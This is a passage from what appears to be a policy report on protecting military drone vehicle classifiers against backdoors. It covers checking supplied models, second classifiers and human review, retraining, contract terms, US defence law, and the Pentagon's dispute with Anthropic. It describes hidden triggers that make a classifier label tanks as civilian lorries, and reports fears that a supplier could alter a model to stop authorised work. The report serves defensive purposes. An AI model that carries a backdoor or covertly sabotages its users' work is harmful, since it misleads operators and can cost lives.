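$$f(x) = \sum_S c_S \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

over all groups $S$ of the inputs. The method requires every coefficient $c_S$ of the correct rule to be either zero or fairly large. An accurate model has to reproduce the large coefficients, so the buyer can find them by querying it. The buyer then ignores the model's own values for them and estimates them afresh from trusted labels. Shallow decision trees are among the rules this covers, and for some of them the method is faster than any known way of learning from examples alone.

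For a linear rule, suppose that the buyer wants a prediction for input $x^*$. The buyer picks two random points on a straight line through $x^*$, at distances $t_1$ and $t_2$ from it, and asks the model for their values $y_1$ and $y_2$. Extending the line back to $x^*$ gives

$$y^* = \frac{t_2 y_1 - t_1 y_2}{t_2 - t_1}$$

Each point in the pair, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the region, so it rarely lands on one of the few inputs the supplier has corrupted. The buyer repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the results. The method needs no trusted labels, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to $n$.

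Choosing distant points also overcomes a weakness in the noise-averaging defence. That defence queries the model only close to $x^*$, so a supplier can defeat it by corrupting the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input.

The ministry cannot use these results on its classifier. No simple formula of the kinds in the table is known to turn pixels into vehicle labels, and drone images are not spread evenly over all possible images. The growth in errors would also be a problem, because a colour image 640 pixels square has about 1.2 million values ($n$). To predict within $\delta$, the basic linear method needs a supplied model that is usually accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$, about one 25-millionth of the permitted error. The researchers describe their work as preliminary evidence that such methods might one day protect real models.

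### Safeguards outside the model

#### A second classifier

The ministry can run a second classifier from another supplier on the same images. Suppose that a trigger makes classifier A label tanks as civilian lorries 97% of the time. Classifier B has no backdoor and misses 5% of tanks. The system alerts an analyst if either one reports a tank. Out of 100 tanks carrying the trigger, the results would be:

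| | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated classifiers | 97 | 5 | About 5 |
| Same backdoored pretrained model | 97 | 97 | At least 94 |

In the first case, B recognises almost every tank that A misses. In the second, both classifiers inherited the backdoor and each recognises only three of the 100 tanks, so at most six can set off an alert. Two suppliers may fine-tune the same public encoder or use the same labelling company, so the ministry should compare their bills of materials before treating their classifiers as independent. Two classifiers without a backdoor may also miss the same distant or half-hidden vehicles, so B could miss more than 5% of the tanks that A misses.

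Defending against a backdoor that makes friendly vehicles look like enemy tanks requires the opposite rule. The system should treat a vehicle as a target only if both classifiers classify it as one. A ministry worried about both kinds of error can have a person review every case where the classifiers disagree.

Reviewing the images on which two classifiers disagree takes time. If each classifier independently mislabeled 5% of 10,000 vehicle images a day, they would disagree on about 950. At 20 seconds an image, reviewing those would take more than five hours a day.

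#### A second type of sensor

A second type of sensor can make a backdoor harder to exploit. Paint that triggers a camera classifier should not affect radar, and an infrared camera may show a hot engine under a misleading panel. The ministry gains most if the second sensor has its own classifier, trained on separate data by a different supplier, because an attacker would then need two backdoors and a way to activate both at once. But the second sensor adds cost and weight, and it may not cover the same ground at the same moment.

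#### Human review

Since a backdoor can keep tanks out of the alerts, analysts should also check a random sample of the images that the classifier dismissed, and label each one before seeing the classifier's answer. If they check a share $s$ of these images, the chance of seeing at least one of $m$ hidden tanks is

$$1 - (1-s)^m$$

A random 2% sample has an 18% chance of including at least one of ten hidden tanks, assuming one image of each, and a 64% chance if there are 50. Random review is therefore more likely to expose repeated use of a trigger than to stop its first use. Staff can improve the odds by sampling more heavily where other intelligence suggests tanks are present.

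#### Limits on what a label can do

The ministry can let the classifier point a camera or move an image up an analyst's queue without letting it release a weapon. It should also prevent a harmless label, such as "civilian lorry", from removing a vehicle from the map on its own.

In the earlier estimate, each enemy use of a backdoor in a classifier that guided a weapon had a 90% chance of changing a decision, and the expected number of deaths was 0.072. Independent confirmation that cut this chance to 20% would reduce expected deaths to 0.016, even though the classifier would be just as likely to have a backdoor. The confirmation has to use evidence other than the classifier's label, because an operator who simply approves the label adds little protection.

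#### A way to withdraw the model

Withdrawing the classifier after someone notices a backdoor limits how often an enemy can use it. The ministry needs a replacement ready on the drone, such as an older classifier from a different source or a mode in which people watch the video. Staff should practise switching to the replacement, and a drone that loses its radio link should switch to a safe mode automatically. The ministry should keep the images and outputs that led to the withdrawal, since they may contain the examples needed to reconstruct the trigger.

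### Retraining from scratch

The ministry can avoid the supplier's weights by training a standard network from random starting weights, on its own machines, with labels from cleared staff. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that a buyer with enough trusted data always has this option, so a method for removing backdoors is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training from scratch. Eggen and colleagues note that fine-tuning for long enough eventually amounts to retraining.

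For a vehicle classifier, labelling probably costs more than computing. At two minutes each, labelling 50,000 images takes about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The table compares this with the other measures, using the same invented workload of 10,000 images a day.

| Measure | Staff time in the first year | Effect on ordinary images | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
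| Fine-tuning on trusted images | Days, if the images exist | Small loss of accuracy | The backdoor survives |
| Input filter | Weeks to build and test | Rejects some clean images | An unfamiliar trigger gets through |
| Second classifier, all disagreements reviewed | About 1,900 hours | More errors caught | Both classifiers share a backdoor |
| Random review of 2% of images | About 400 hours | Few errors caught | The enemy uses the trigger only briefly |
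| Retraining with all labels by cleared staff | About 1,700 hours | Possibly lower accuracy | A dishonest insider, a bad code library or a natural trojan |

Reviewing a year's disagreements would take more time than labelling the whole training set once, and the reviewing continues every year. Retraining could therefore take less time overall if the ministry expects to keep the classifier. The ministry would still need new labels as vehicles and terrain change.

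The main drawback of retraining may be lower accuracy, because a pretrained encoder has learned from far more images than the ministry owns. If the supplied classifier is 94% accurate and the retrained one is 90% accurate, the retrained one makes 400 more mistakes on every 10,000 images. Some of those mistakes could lead to deaths even without sabotage.

The ministry can use more than one of these measures. It already needs a classifier trained from random weights as a reference for its sensor trial, and that classifier shares no weights with any supplier's model. The same classifier can run on the drone as the second classifier and take over if the ministry has to withdraw the first.

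## Setting security requirements in defence contracts

A ministry can scan a classifier's weights, repeat its training or repair it only if the supplier has agreed to hand over the necessary files. The ministry should get that agreement before signing, while several suppliers are still competing for the contract. After signing, the contractor can charge extra for each file or refuse to provide it.

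### Contract terms and the checks they allow

| Term | What the ministry gets | What it can then do |
|---|---|---|
| White-box access | The weights and network design, including any compressed version that will run on the drone | Compare the design with a published one, scan for backdoors, prune or fine-tune |
| Training records | The images, labels, program and settings, and a record of who labelled each image | Relabel a sample, repeat the training with its own random seed |
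| Disclosure | The names of all subcontractors, public datasets and pretrained models | Complete its AI bill of materials, check that two classifiers do not share an encoder |
| Right to test and retrain | Permission to test the model in any way, change it and train other models on its outputs | Run secret field trials, distil the model, retrain it on new footage |
| Notice of incidents | A report within a fixed time, with the evidence | Withdraw the model, collect examples of the trigger |
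| Control of updates | A veto over every change | Repeat its tests before using a new version |

The contract should name the files the supplier must deliver and their format, because a supplier could satisfy a requirement for "the model" with a sealed one that the ministry cannot inspect. It should also let the ministry share the files with outside testers, since few defence ministries have enough experts of their own.

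Contractors will probably resist handing over training data more than any other requirement. As a compromise, the ministry could bring its own computer to the contractor's premises, inspect the data and repeat the training there, and take away only the weights. The contractor keeps its data, and the ministry still controls the machine and the random seed.

The main contractor also has to put the same terms into its subcontracts. In the example bill of materials, a labelling company passed a third of its work to another firm. Without matching terms, the second firm would have no duty to record who labelled what.

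A supplier's promise that its model contains no backdoor gives the ministry limited protection, because the supplier may not know about a backdoor and the ministry may be unable to prove that anyone planted it. A term based on measured behaviour is easier to enforce. For example, the contract could require the supplier to correct the weakness or take the model back if a visible marking cuts the supplied classifier's accuracy by at least 30 points more than it cuts the reference classifier's. The ministry would not have to show whether the cause was sabotage or a natural trojan.

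The table mainly suits Offer A. Under Offer B, the ministry needs contract terms that require three things for the rented machines: the names of administrators with access during the run, log entries sent out as they are written, and a hash of each checkpoint when the machine saves it. Under Offer C, the ministry has no contract with the publisher of the public model, only a licence that anyone can accept. The publisher has no duty to warn the ministry of a break-in, so the ministry must rely on its own checks.

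### US law for fiscal 2026

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets US defence policy. The fiscal 2026 act took effect on 18 December 2025, and three of its sections are relevant to backdoors.

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) concerns the Pentagon's own practices. It gave the secretary of defence 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put a department-wide policy on AI security into effect. The policy must cover model tampering, supply chain attacks and malicious code in saved model files, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems. The secretary had until 31 August 2026 to report to the armed services committees on current practice and its gaps, including the risks of using models from companies in foreign countries of concern.

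The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) extends security requirements to suppliers. It requires the Pentagon to write a security framework covering data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and dishonest insiders. The framework applies to the weights, source code and training data of AI systems that the Pentagon acquires, and to the software used to evaluate whether a model is trustworthy. It should build on existing rules such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors' computer security.

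Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to amend its procurement regulations, or do something similar, so that contractors have to follow the framework. Congress set no deadline for the framework or the new regulations, and asked only for a progress update by 16 June 2026. The section does not bind contractors by itself, so until the Pentagon changes its regulations, a supplier's duties depend on its own contract.

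The section covers any organisation with a Pentagon contract or agreement to develop, deploy, store or host AI. If the ministry in the example were the Pentagon, the section would cover the contractor under Offer A and the cloud provider under Offer B, but not the publisher of a free model under Offer C. A labelling firm that deals only with the main contractor might not be covered either, unless the regulations require contractors to pass the requirements on to their subcontractors.

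The framework must prioritise the most capable AI systems, and a vehicle classifier is a small one. But it must also match security to the damage that theft or tampering could do, which would favour strict rules for a classifier that guides a weapon. Neither section gives the Pentagon a right to a supplier's weights or training data, so its buyers still have to negotiate for them.

The third provision, section 1533, creates a team to write a common method for assessing AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the method will include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026) explains that the Pentagon must use the method on all its major AI systems. Kraus suspects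 that the Pentagon may apply it less cautiously than the text suggests, because its own AI strategy puts speed first. He sees more agreement between Congress and the Pentagon on cybersecurity.

### Bills that would require suppliers to report incidents

On 2 June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, in the U.S. Senate, which referred it to its Armed Services Committee. The bill would put a reporting clause into contracts with suppliers of "frontier" models, large models that the secretary of defence designates as important to national security.

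A supplier would have 72 hours to report poisoned or altered training data, tampering with saved weights or the update system, or a break-in anywhere in its supply chain. It would have seven days to report a backdoor or another serious weakness. The first report would have to describe, as far as the supplier knew, how the compromise happened, which models it affected and whether anyone had altered weights or data.

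The clause would probably not cover a vehicle classifier. A ministry could still borrow its wording, but should shorten the seven-day reporting deadline because a drone may analyse tens of thousands of images in a week. A supplier that has found a backdoor can send a warning long before it understands the cause.

Another part of the bill would cover a classifier of any size that recommends targets for lethal strikes. A senior official would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested the classifier in realistic conditions, including against an adversary where feasible, and had prepared a fallback in case it was compromised.

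Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed a second bill in October. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would apply to companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to disclose who has access to their weights and training, report any sabotage, and confirm at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate. Kraus notes that most federal AI legislation passes as part of the yearly defence act, so provisions from either bill could become law that way.

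### The multinational guidance of March 2026

Security agencies from eight countries, including Australia, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States, support the guidance that the report has cited from NCSC New Zealand. It is voluntary and addresses organisations of all kinds, not armed forces in particular. Its advice on contracts matches much of what the ministry needs:

- Identify every supplier, distributor and subcontractor, and require an AI bill of materials.
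- Make direct suppliers and the firms behind them report weaknesses and incidents when they discover them.
- Write audit rights, limits on the use of the buyer's data, and each side's security duties into the contract.
- Approve specific versions of a model, and test each new version before using it.

The agencies also recommend reproducible builds, in which the developer releases a model's components and instructions so that the buyer can assemble the model and check the result. Assembling the model this way is close to repeating the contractor's training. For each kind of risk, the agencies give a question to ask suppliers, such as how the supplier makes sure nobody has maliciously modified a model. A ministry could send these questions to all bidders and compare the answers.

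The guidance contains no time limits, accuracy thresholds or sample sizes, and leaves each organisation to decide which measures matter most. A contract that only required a supplier to "follow the guidance" would therefore be hard to enforce.

### British and NATO rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence uses a standard cyber security condition, DEFCON 658, in contracts that involve its information. Suppliers must meet controls that depend on the assessed risk, report cyber incidents and pass the same duties on to their subcontractors. These requirements would make it harder for an intruder to reach labels held by a contractor. But the condition covers computer security in general and gives the ministry no right to inspect a model's weights or repeat its training.

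JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, is internal policy, so it applies to suppliers only through the terms that officials write into contracts. NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists principles such as reliability and traceability. These are too general to serve as contract terms, but allies could cite them when asking suppliers for training records.

### Excluding suppliers by name or country

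Some governments also ban particular suppliers. Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 act bars the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and its backer High Flyer, with waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. The Congressional Research Service describes the ban as also covering systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but Kraus reads the section as only requiring the secretary of defence to consider guidance that would restrict them.

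Banning a supplier makes sense where a hostile government can order it to tamper with its product. A ban is also easy to apply, since the ministry only has to check who is selling. But much of the danger comes from people other than the supplier. The attacker who edited the SSH Decorator code library in 2018 had stolen its author's password, and anyone could buy the expired domains behind public image collections. The agencies that issued the multinational guidance recommend using trusted sources but warn that this does not eliminate the risk.

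Suppose that five organisations contributed to a classifier. One is from a hostile country and has a 2% chance of being the source of a backdoor, while each of the others has a 0.5% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one backdoor is

$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.995^4 \approx 3.9\%$$

Replacing the riskiest organisation with another that has a 0.5% chance reduces this to

$$1 - 0.995^5 \approx 2.5\%$$

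The figures are invented, but they show how a ban can be worthwhile and still leave most of the risk in place.

A ban on a named company can miss its components, because a domestic contractor might fine-tune the company's public model and sell the result under its own brand. The ministry can enforce the ban only if the contract requires the contractor to disclose every model used to build its product. Ownership can also change, so the contract should require notice when a supplier or subcontractor is sold.

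### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In the best-known exclusion of 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, a "supply chain risk" after the two disagreed about how the military could use Claude. The case did not involve a planted backdoor. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

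In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into AI contracts. Anthropic accepted most military uses but would not drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave it until 27 February to agree, and it refused. In early March, he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

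#### Each side's account

The Pentagon's case rested largely on a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael cited the refusal and Anthropic's ability to change Claude's weights and safeguards. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software.

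Anthropic suggested the episode reflected a misunderstanding, and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and believed existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

#### Two court rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached different results. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the designation under the narrower law was illegal. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had done so without giving it a hearing first. By then, the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic kept "backdoor access" to Claude after delivery, meaning a way into a running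 system rather than a hidden trigger in the weights. The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's designation under the broader law by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing authorised work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The judges decided that the company's motives did not matter under that law. They did not find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything, and Bot Mutiny quotes them as having no reason to doubt its "noble intentions". The dissenting judge thought that the law covered only deceptive, subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing limits on the use of its product.

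In an earlier order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the same court also attributed the decision to a refusal by Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

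#### What a buyer can learn from the case

The appeals court's argument about updates applies to any supplier. Anthropic might be unable to switch off a model it has delivered, but it shapes the next version through training, and the majority observed that the Pentagon cannot use AI "trapped in amber". A ministry that can only accept or reject a supplier's updates to a vehicle classifier has the same problem. It can keep an old version that gradually loses accuracy as vehicles change, or accept a new one whose training it did not see. A right to retrain lets the ministry update the classifier itself instead.

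Buyers should also keep disagreements about permitted uses separate from security findings. If one label covers both, another ministry that sees it cannot tell whether to search its own copies for a backdoor. A supplier might also become less willing to admit a problem if it expects a ban.

The case also shows how limited a ban can be. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers told the California court that the narrower designation would not have stopped a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system.

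### Delay and the cost to small suppliers

Critics can argue that strict security terms keep useful AI from soldiers. In its AI strategy, quoted by Kraus, the Pentagon says that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The U.S. Congress wrote this concern into section 1513. The Pentagon has to weigh slower development against the security gained, and tailor its requirements to the work each contractor does.

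If a new classifier is 94% accurate and the current one is 90% accurate, delaying the new one by a month means about 12,000 extra mistakes at 10,000 images a day. But ordinary mistakes are spread over many vehicles and days, whereas an enemy can time the errors from a backdoor to coincide with an attack. The ministry can also shorten the delay by reviewing the data and the network's design while the contractor is still training the model.

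Fixed costs would fall hardest on small suppliers, which Section 1513 does not mention. If a security audit cost $200,000, it would take 20% of a $1 million contract but 0.2% of a $100 million one. A small company with a good classifier might decide not to bid, which would leave the ministry with fewer suppliers and make it harder to find a second classifier from an unrelated source.

The October bill avoids this problem by covering only companies with deals of $100 million or more. That is a poor threshold for backdoors, because the damage depends on what the classifier does, and a $1 million model could guide a weapon.

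Some terms also take much more work to meet than others. A small company can deliver the weights, name its subcontractors and report incidents in little time, though it may worry about its trade secrets. Certifying its offices and computers can take months. The ministry could therefore require the first three terms in every contract and reserve full certification for classifiers that guide weapons. It could also pay for the audit, or lend a small supplier a secure machine for the final training run.
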